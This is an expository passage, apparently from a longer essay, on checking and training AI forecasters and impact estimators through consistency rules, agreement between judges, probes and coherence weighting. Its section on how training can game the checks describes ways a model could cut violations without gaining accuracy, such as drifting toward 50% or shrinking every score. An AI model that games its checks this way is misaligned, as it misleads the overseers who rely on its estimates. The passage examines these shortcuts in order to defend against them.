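The solution is $a = 0.12$ and $b = 3$, so 1,000 filters alone are worth 120. If an estimator is also additive and scores both anchors correctly, it is right about every other combination of filters and dispensers in similar districts. Without additivity, the two trials would not be enough to determine a third programme's impact with certainty. With $k$ kinds of input, the tester needs $k$ anchors that aren't combinations of one another, and can use any further anchors to test whether the effects add up.

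Errors in the anchors can grow in the estimate. If the second trial overstates the effect by 10%, giving 198, then $b$ is 3.51 and a programme of 200 dispensers scores 703 instead of 600, which is 17% too high.

Monotonicity provides a weaker guarantee. If 1,000 filters are known to yield a score of 120 and 2,000 a score of 210, the true score for 1,500 filters lies between those values, so an estimate of 160 is off by at most 50.

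The programmes people can measure are not a random sample, because they mostly have quick and frequent effects, such as fewer bouts of diarrhoea. If none of the anchors includes an effect, as is probably true of adult earnings, they can't determine how much weight it should get. An estimator could then get every anchor's impact right and still be wrong about the hard-to-measure effects that make ground truth scarce.

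### Reliability as a ceiling

Repeated scoring can also limit how accurate an estimator could be. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between programmes and not from noise. Write a score as $X = S + E$, where $S$ is the stable part and $E$ is noise unrelated to the true score $Y$. If $\rho$ is the reliability, then

$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \text{corr}(S, Y)\sqrt{\rho} \le \sqrt{\rho}.$$

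If scores have a reliability of 0.81, their correlation with the truth can't exceed 0.9. In the invented scores for three programmes in the section on wording, differences between programmes accounted for 84% of the variance, so the reliability was 0.84 and the maximum correlation was 0.92. Averaging ten wordings would raise the reliability to 0.98 and the maximum correlation to 0.99.

A tester who only repeats the same wording would also get a ceiling of 0.99 for a single score, because the effect of that wording would look like a stable difference between programmes. That ceiling is valid but higher than it needs to be.

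Passing these checks does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. An estimator that scores programmes by the length of the charity's name would be perfectly reliable, because it gives the same score every time, but it would presumably be useless for estimating impact. Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimator whose scores are all double the true impact could still have a correlation of 1 with true impact.

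### Estimating error from agreement

If several estimators agree, it is natural to trust them more. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked out when agreement between yes/no classifiers reveals how often they are wrong. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are their error rates and $e_{ij}$ is the rate at which both err together, their agreement rate is

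$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

If the errors are independent, $e_{ij} = e_i e_j$, and the formula becomes

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j).$$

Three classifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. For example, suppose three estimators decide whether grants beat handing out cash, and they agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of grants, depending on the pair. Then

$$(1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

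so the first estimator errs 10% of the time, and the others 20% and 30%. The tester also has to assume that all three do better than chance, because reversing every answer would leave the agreement rates unchanged.

The weakest assumption is that the estimators' errors are independent. Suppose each of the three estimators is wrong on 20% of grants, but half of those errors are shared by all three because they rely on the same misleading trial. If their other errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of grants, and the formula puts their error rates at about 10% because it misses the shared errors. Analysts who rely on the same pooled trials, or language models trained on similar text, could easily share errors like this.

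Platanios and colleagues tested classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages, on whether phrases belonged to categories such as rivers or birds. NELL's designers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but pairs erred together roughly nine times as often as expected under independence. Error rates estimated by assuming independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, a large error given that many of the true rates were below 10%, and some of the estimates were impossible values.

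They therefore relaxed the assumption that errors are independent. Among all the error rates that fit the observed agreement, their method picks those closest to independence. This reduced the average miss to 0.5 points, though the method also used a fourth classifier. On a second data set, which used brain scans of people reading a novel, it missed by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 with four. The method would not have helped with the misleading trial, because independent errors of about 10% fit those agreement rates perfectly.

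A later paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), adds logical constraints between categories and reports better results than competing methods. It also notes that medical researchers face this problem when evaluating diagnostic tests without a gold standard. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects that the formula for independent errors can contradict itself. Error rates on a finite test are ratios of whole numbers, but the formula contains a square root and can give an irrational number. An irrational result proves that the errors on that test weren't exactly independent. The objection seems mild, though, because errors in a finite sample are rarely exactly independent even when their causes are, and the formula can still be close.

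Corrada-Emmanuel drops the assumptions and accepts weaker conclusions. In one example, the creators of MT-Bench and GPT-4 each judged the same 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose both judges got at least a fraction $\tau$ of each category right. Then the first answer can be truly better in at most $4/\tau$ pairs and the second in at most $10/\tau$, and at most $3/\tau$ pairs can be true ties. These limits must add up to at least 25, so $\tau$ is at most 17/25. Whatever the right verdicts are, at least one judge got no more than 68% of some category right.

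*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build alarms that go off when at least one judge must be below a required standard. The alarms give no false positives, but they can miss any number of bad judges, because judges who agree completely could all be wrong.

### Agreement between copies of one model

Another approach compares a model with a retrained copy of itself. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures with different random starting points. On new pictures, the two copies disagreed 30.7% of the time and were wrong 33.7% of the time. Across many such pairs, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

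They prove that the two are equal on average if the collection of copies is calibrated, meaning that when 70% of copies answer "yes", the right answer is "yes" in 70% of such cases. Two random copies then disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42.$$

A random copy is wrong when it predicts "no" and the answer is "yes", or the reverse. This also has probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the copies aren't calibrated, the disagreement rate and the error rate differ by no more than a measure of the copies' calibration error.

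Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that estimating a model's error from disagreement between its copies is circular, because measuring calibration on new data requires the right answers, which the tester lacks. They also found that calibration gets worse as copies disagree more, so the estimate is least trustworthy when a warning would matter most. In one of their examples, a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when the right answer is "yes" 70% of the time. Two of its answers disagree 32% of the time, but each is wrong 62% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity but suggest that calibration may be safe to assume on data like the training data. Nobody can safely assume it for a language model that scores grants unlike any whose outcome is known.

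### A consistency check inside a language model

In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a consistency check to look for what a language model knows, as opposed to what it writes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes/no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". A small formula called a probe converts the model's internal activations for each statement into a probability $p$. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

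$$\left(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\right)^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2.$$

The first term enforces the negation rule, and the second penalises the probe for answering 50% to everything. No step uses the right answers, yet the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own direct answers.

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the constraint doesn't single out knowledge, because a probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words. If the probe gives $x^+$ a probability of 1 and $x^-$ a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero. In their experiments, when they added one of two random words to the end of film reviews, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive. When the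 text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn Alice's opinion.

The accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured is real, but it must depend on which properties happen to stand out in the model's activations. A probe trained on an impact estimator's statements about filters might detect whether the model represents a statement as true, or whether it represents it as something a charity would claim. Both would satisfy the negation rule, so distinguishing them would again require anchor cases.

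### Does every rule apply?

All the lower bounds on error assume that the true answers obey the rule. For some rules, people dispute whether a sensible estimator has to follow them.

The best-known case concerns subjective expected utility, the theory that a rational person has one probability distribution and one utility function and maximises expected utility. Andrews describes a test of it based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito. The tester gives an estimator a budget for contracts that each pay out in one kind of year, then repeats this at different prices. Suppose the estimator buys more wet-year contracts and fewer dry-year contracts in the first round than in the second. If one distribution and one utility function with diminishing returns explain both choices, the price of wet-year contracts relative to dry-year ones can't have been higher in the first round. The full test applies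 this reasoning to every chain of choices, so it checks beliefs and preferences together. Andrews knows of no one who has run it on language models.

The theory rules out ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for known risks over unknown ones. Suppose people in district D fall ill because of either germs or arsenic in the water, and experts put the chance of germs anywhere from 30% to 70%. Chlorine would yield 100 healthy life-years if the cause is germs, arsenic filters would yield 100 if it is arsenic, and each would yield nothing otherwise. A cautious estimator scores each programme by its lowest chance of working, which gives 30 for each. Doing both is certain to yield 100, but the two scores add up to 60, so they break additivity and imply that the probabilities of the two causes add up to only 60%.

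Such an estimator can't be Dutch-booked in the usual way, because the theorem assumes a single price for buying and selling. Someone betting on its estimates would pay up to $0.30 for a ticket on either cause but wouldn't sell one for less than $0.70. Andrews accepts that some people may want a system to behave like this when it faces real uncertainty, and points to weaker sets of axioms that allow it. In one of them, by Gilboa and Schmeidler, people compare options by their lowest expected result across a set of probability distributions, and choose the option for which that result is highest.

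The defence mostly fails for an impact estimator, which is supposed to state an expected effect, because no single distribution gives both programmes an expected effect of 30. A foundation that wants to be cautious can apply that caution when it chooses between grants. If the evidence doesn't justify any single probability of germs, the tester can ask for a range of scores and check that the lowest score for one programme plus the highest score for the other is 100. Here each programme would score 30 to 70. More bad estimators pass this weaker check, including one that gives "0 to 100" for both programmes.

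Andrews also suggests keeping a model in one role throughout a test, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. If a foundation asks a model to give a score first as a sceptical economist and then as the charity's fundraiser, a difference between the scores isn't necessarily an error.

Fluri and colleagues list a different problem among the limits of their method, which is that predictions can influence their own outcomes. Suppose other donors will join the filter programme only if the published probability of their joining is high. Publishing an estimate of 90% could then bring them in, while publishing 10% could keep them away. An estimator that gives both answers to the same question would fail an invariance check, although either answer could turn out well calibrated once published. A tester can avoid this by stating in the description that nobody outside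 the foundation will see the estimate.

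## Correcting and training estimators with the checks

Testers can also use violations to improve an estimator. The mildest repair is to average repeated answers, and the strongest is to train the estimator until its answers no longer contradict each other. Stronger methods usually remove more violations, but not always more error.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on the same questions in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Their base forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, answered 1,587 yes/no questions that came out between May and July 2026. The questions were from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote linked questions: the negation, a chain of broader and narrower events and, for some questions, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. Sets averaged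 about seven questions, and GPT-5.1 answered each question separately.

### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 lowered its Brier score by 6.6%. It also reduced squared violations by 76% in negation pairs, but by only 21% in lists of three or more alternatives.

Averaging ten independent runs leaves a tenth of the noise variance, so if noise caused all the violations, their squared size would fall by 90%. The observed falls therefore imply that noise accounts for about 84% of the squared violations in negation pairs (0.76/0.9), but only about 23% of those in the lists (0.21/0.9). The rest of the inconsistency in the lists is systematic, so more runs would not remove it.

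### Projection onto consistent answers

Projection removes every violation of the rules it covers by changing the estimator's answers to the nearest set that satisfies those rules. The earlier estimator scores the filters at 120, a handwashing campaign at 85 where the filters are coming anyway, and both programmes together at 160. The first two scores should add up to the third, but their sum is 45 too high. Projection therefore lowers each of the first two by 15 and raises the third by 15, giving 105, 70 and 175.

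Equal shifts make sense only if the three scores are equally reliable. If the standard deviation across repeated runs is 10 for the first score and 20 for the others, the variances are 100, 400 and 400. Dividing the gap of 45 in proportion to the variances moves the first score by 5 and the others by 20, to 115, 65 and 180. This adjustment accounts for noise but not for bias, which repeated runs can't reveal.

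As the previous section explained, projecting incoherent probabilities always lowers their total squared error. The answer a foundation cares about can still get worse. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so the forecasts are incoherent, and projection changes both to 45%. Whether that helps depends on the true probabilities:

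| True probabilities | Squared distance of the first forecast from the truth | Squared distance of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.01 before, 0.0025 after | 0.01 before, 0.0025 after | 0.02 before, 0.005 after |
| 40% and 30% | 0 before, 0.0025 after | 0.04 before, 0.0225 after | 0.04 before, 0.025 after |

In the last row, the first forecast was exactly right until projection changed it, so someone who needed only that forecast would have done better not to project.

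Their results for negation pairs suggest that this happens in practice. Each question has two estimates of its probability: the direct answer, and 1 minus the answer to the negation. Projecting the pair averages the two. If their errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the squared error of the average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1 - e_2)^2}{4}.$$

The Brier score was 0.1517 for the original questions and 0.1765 for their negations, and the squared gap averaged 0.0468. Averaging each pair would therefore have produced a Brier score of about

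$$\frac{0.1517 + 0.1765}{2} - \frac{0.0468}{4} \approx 0.1524.$$

The total Brier score across the original and negated questions would have fallen by about 7%, but forecasts on the original questions would have become slightly worse, because GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the negations. Projection that used all the linked questions lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%.

Paleka and colleagues built a similar repair into a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, writes a linked one, asks a model for both probabilities, and finds the prices at which a bettor would make the largest guaranteed profit. These prices are consistent with each other, and the system returns the one for the original question. For example, if the model gives 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, the system answers about 45%.

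A system that corrects a model's answer by combining it with the answer to a related question can still give contradictory answers. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system combines the first two answers into about 55% for the first question, and the last two into about 65% for the second. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. When the related question is a negation, each further round doubles the number of answers needed.

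With GPT-4o-mini as the model, these rounds made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the system used. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for expected evidence. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Cost limited testing to a few setups, so a system that used all ten rules might do better.

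### Weighting judges by their coherence

A foundation with several judges can give more weight to the more coherent ones. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent set, then gave more weight to people whose answers had moved less. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

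Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, describe the design. In two experiments, 58 psychology students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics, such as:

- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man on the moon.

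The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "either". Someone who knows the answer will give Armstrong 100%, Aldrin 0% and "either" 100%, which is coherent. Someone who is guessing might give 60%, 50% and 80%. Projection moves each of these guesses by 10 points, a total distance of $\sqrt{3 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.17$.

A common formula turns a distance $d$ into a weight of $e^{-\beta d}$, where a larger $\beta$ penalises incoherence more heavily. Suppose two judges have distances of 0.05 and 0.15. The more coherent judge gets 1.1 times the other's weight if $\beta$ is 1, 2.7 times if it is 10, and about 22,000 times if it is 100, which makes the group estimate almost identical to that judge's own.

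Other researchers have tried weighting on other kinds of question. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from around 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than unweighted projection did. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan and colleagues, 2019) tested several kinds of weights, including a rank-based one that gives the second most coherent judge half the weight of the most coherent.

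The intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) did not benefit. The 50 UK analysts estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in it. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

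The analysts' four probabilities added up to well over 100%, averaging 177% among those who used a structured method taught by intelligence agencies and 154% among the rest. When the analysts gave probabilities for just two groups, friendly and hostile, the totals averaged close to 100%, so a negation check would have found little wrong on average.

The researchers measured accuracy by the average absolute distance from the Bayesian answers and ran the same repairs on random numbers:

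| | Analysts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After projection | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After projection and averaging over a large group | 0.09 | about 0.14 |

Projection reduced the analysts' error by 35%, and combining it with a simple average of all 50 analysts reduced the error by 61%. These gains are weak evidence of the analysts' knowledge, because random numbers improved almost as much. The 0.14 follows from symmetry, because projected random answers average 25% per tribe, which is 0.135 from the Bayesian answers. Even after projection, the average analyst was less accurate than someone who answered 25% for each of the four tribes. The group's error of 0.09 was about the same as the 0.095 from ignoring the traits and repeating the tribes' population shares.

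Weighting the analysts by coherence did slightly worse than weighting them equally. The formula correctly gave anyone who answered 50% for every tribe only 8% of a coherent judge's weight. But it would give full weight to someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for each of the four tribes, because those answers are perfectly coherent.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed the moon-landing study and four experiments on statistical reasoning to work out when weighting helps. They propose that coherence is linked to accuracy in two ways. It contributes directly in tasks like the tribes problem, where reaching the right answer requires following the rules of probability, while in general-knowledge tasks it is a sign that someone knows the answer. They found support for both links, but the steepest weights sometimes reduced accuracy.

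They also found that weighting by coherence is less useful when the questions are asked in a way that makes coherent answers trivially easy. This matters for language models because they give far fewer contradictory answers when related questions share a prompt. Coherence on one task also poorly predicted accuracy on another, so a foundation shouldn't weight models on climate grants by their coherence on health grants.

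### Reconciling answers by their reasoning

Projection and weighting use only the numbers, but the estimator's explanation for each number may show which one is wrong. In the example with scores of 120, 85 and 160, the estimator may have explained its 85 by listing cases of diarrhoea that the filters would already have prevented. In that case, the 85 should be lowered and the other two scores left unchanged.

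Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to make such corrections. For every question in a linked set, its prompt contained GPT-5.1's probability and reasoning. The model then gave a new probability for each question. Training minimised

$$0.33 \times \text{Brier score} + 0.34 \times \text{squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts} + 0.33 \times \text{violations}.$$

The Brier score came from past questions with known outcomes. On the new questions, the trained model's Brier score was 9.3% lower than GPT-5.1's, and violations were 82–90% lower, depending on the rule. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. "Sums" below combines negation pairs and lists of alternatives:

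| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, sums | Change in violations, nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for violations in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasoning in the prompt | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 with the full prompt but no training | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
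| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules, without the earlier reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

Without the reasoning, the trained model was about as accurate as projection. The version trained without the penalty, by contrast, had more violations but was just as accurate. The linked questions did not significantly improve accuracy either, since a model that read ten explanations of the same question was almost as accurate.

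Yuan and colleagues rightly conclude that improving accuracy and consistency together requires linked questions, reasoning and the penalty, but most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from training on outcomes with the reasoning available. It is uncertain whether even that gain is larger than the gain from simple averaging, because the difference between the full method (9.3%) and the average of ten runs (6.6%) wasn't statistically significant.

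The sixth row is the clearest evidence against judging a repair by its consistency. GPT-5.1 was given the linked questions, its earlier probabilities and the rules, and was told to avoid arbitrary adjustments. Its new forecasts were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the originals.

An impact estimator could use the same prompt design, but training it this way requires outcomes. The forecasting questions resolved soon enough to provide outcomes for training, whereas a foundation has only its anchor cases to train on.

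### Training on outcomes or on consistency

Training on outcomes can reduce violations by itself. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning to reward a model for good forecasts. The model then had fewer arbitrage violations on the tests by Paleka and colleagues, although the training had not targeted consistency. The version of Yuan and colleagues' model without the penalty showed the same effect. A forecaster that learns more about the world should tend to become more consistent, since true probabilities are consistent, but a model can also become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

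Another approach is to train on consistency directly. Andrews, Pres and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the things people want from language models are requirements that link answers to related inputs, such as giving the same answer when a question is paraphrased. They propose optimising for these requirements by imposing them as strict constraints, adding a penalty to the training objective, or pulling the model's distribution of answers towards one that satisfies them. This is attractive for impact estimation because it needs no outcomes, and a tester can generate as many linked questions as the budget allows.

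There is some evidence that such training can improve a model's predictions as well as its consistency. Andrews reports that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial spending data that satisfied GARP, the consistency axiom for budget choices, and that the model became substantially better at predicting what consumers buy. The training presumably helped because real consumers roughly follow GARP. Learning that the effects of separate programmes add up could help an impact estimator for the same reason, but the estimator couldn't learn from that rule how many deaths a filter prevents.

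Andrews recommends his own coherence penalties for measurement and as an addition to other training signals, "not a standalone objective".

### How training can game the checks

A constant forecast of 50% satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules, so training on these rules alone does not reward good forecasts more than this one.

Training can also reward small steps toward answering 50% to everything. Suppose a model gives 90% for an event and 30% for its negation, so the sum exceeds 100% by 20 points. If the model moves every answer halfway to 50%, it gives 70% and 40%, and the excess falls to 10 points. The squared violation falls by 75%, although the model has learned nothing about the event. If the event's true probability was 90%, the expected squared error of the model's answer for the event rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

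An even simpler trick is to shrink all the impact scores. Dividing them by ten also divides every gap by ten, so a penalty on squared gaps in healthy life-years falls by 99%.

Yuan and colleagues' training objective included the Brier score and a penalty for moving away from GPT-5.1's forecasts, both of which discourage such shortcuts. The Brier score can't be computed without outcomes, so only the penalty would be left, and it would preserve any biases in the original forecasts.

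Paleka and colleagues describe the risk as an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. They found that more accurate forecasters tended to be more consistent, but those forecasters had not been trained on the checks. Once a developer trains an estimator on the checks, a low violation rate may reflect the training and no longer indicate accuracy.

### Safeguards

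One safeguard is to keep some rules out of training and test the estimator on them afterwards. ArbitrageForecaster did not improve reliably on other rules, which was visible only because the researchers tested those rules. The held-out rules should include some that an estimator would break by giving the same answer to every question. For example, an estimator trained on negation and paraphrase could be tested on the conditional rule.

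The test questions should also be new, so that the estimator can't pass by memorising them. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing rules at random for each question, or having a second model write questions that it predicts the estimator will fail. Andrews also suggests using a second model, and describing each problem in several ways so that contradictions between the descriptions count as violations.

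A model that searches for failures will also find faulty questions. A faulty question in a test causes one false alarm, but in training it does more damage because it pushes the estimator to obey a rule that doesn't hold. Yuan and colleagues had another model screen the linked questions, and it rejected one of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 lists of alternatives, which are harder to write. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no errors, which puts the error rate for each kind below about 6% with 95% confidence.

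A tester also needs to measure how well the scores distinguish between options. In the earlier example of a filter programme, a handwashing campaign and a bed-net programme, the average scores had a standard deviation of about 24.5 between programmes, and different wordings moved each score by about 10, a ratio of 2.4. Dividing every score by ten makes the scores look more consistent, but it reduces both figures equally and leaves the ratio at 2.4. Averaging ten wordings reduces only the spread between wordings, to about 3.2, and raises the ratio to 7.7. The ratio also depends on how different the programmes are, so the tester should use the same programmes to compare it before and after training.

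A useless rule can still produce a high ratio. For example, an estimator could score every programme at 0.12 healthy life-years per item handed out, whatever the item. Its scores would differ widely between large and small programmes, add up correctly and stay the same after rewording. It would correctly give 1,000 filters a score of 120, but it would also give 1,000 umbrellas a score of 120.

Anchor cases can catch this if they cover different kinds of programme and the developer has not used them in training. The tester compares the estimator's error on each anchor before and after the correction. If the correction made no real difference to accuracy, each estimate would be equally likely to move towards or away from the known effect. With 20 independent anchors, 15 or more estimates would then improve only about 2% of the time. If violations fall sharply but only ten of the 20 estimates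 improve, the tester has no evidence that the estimator has become more accurate.
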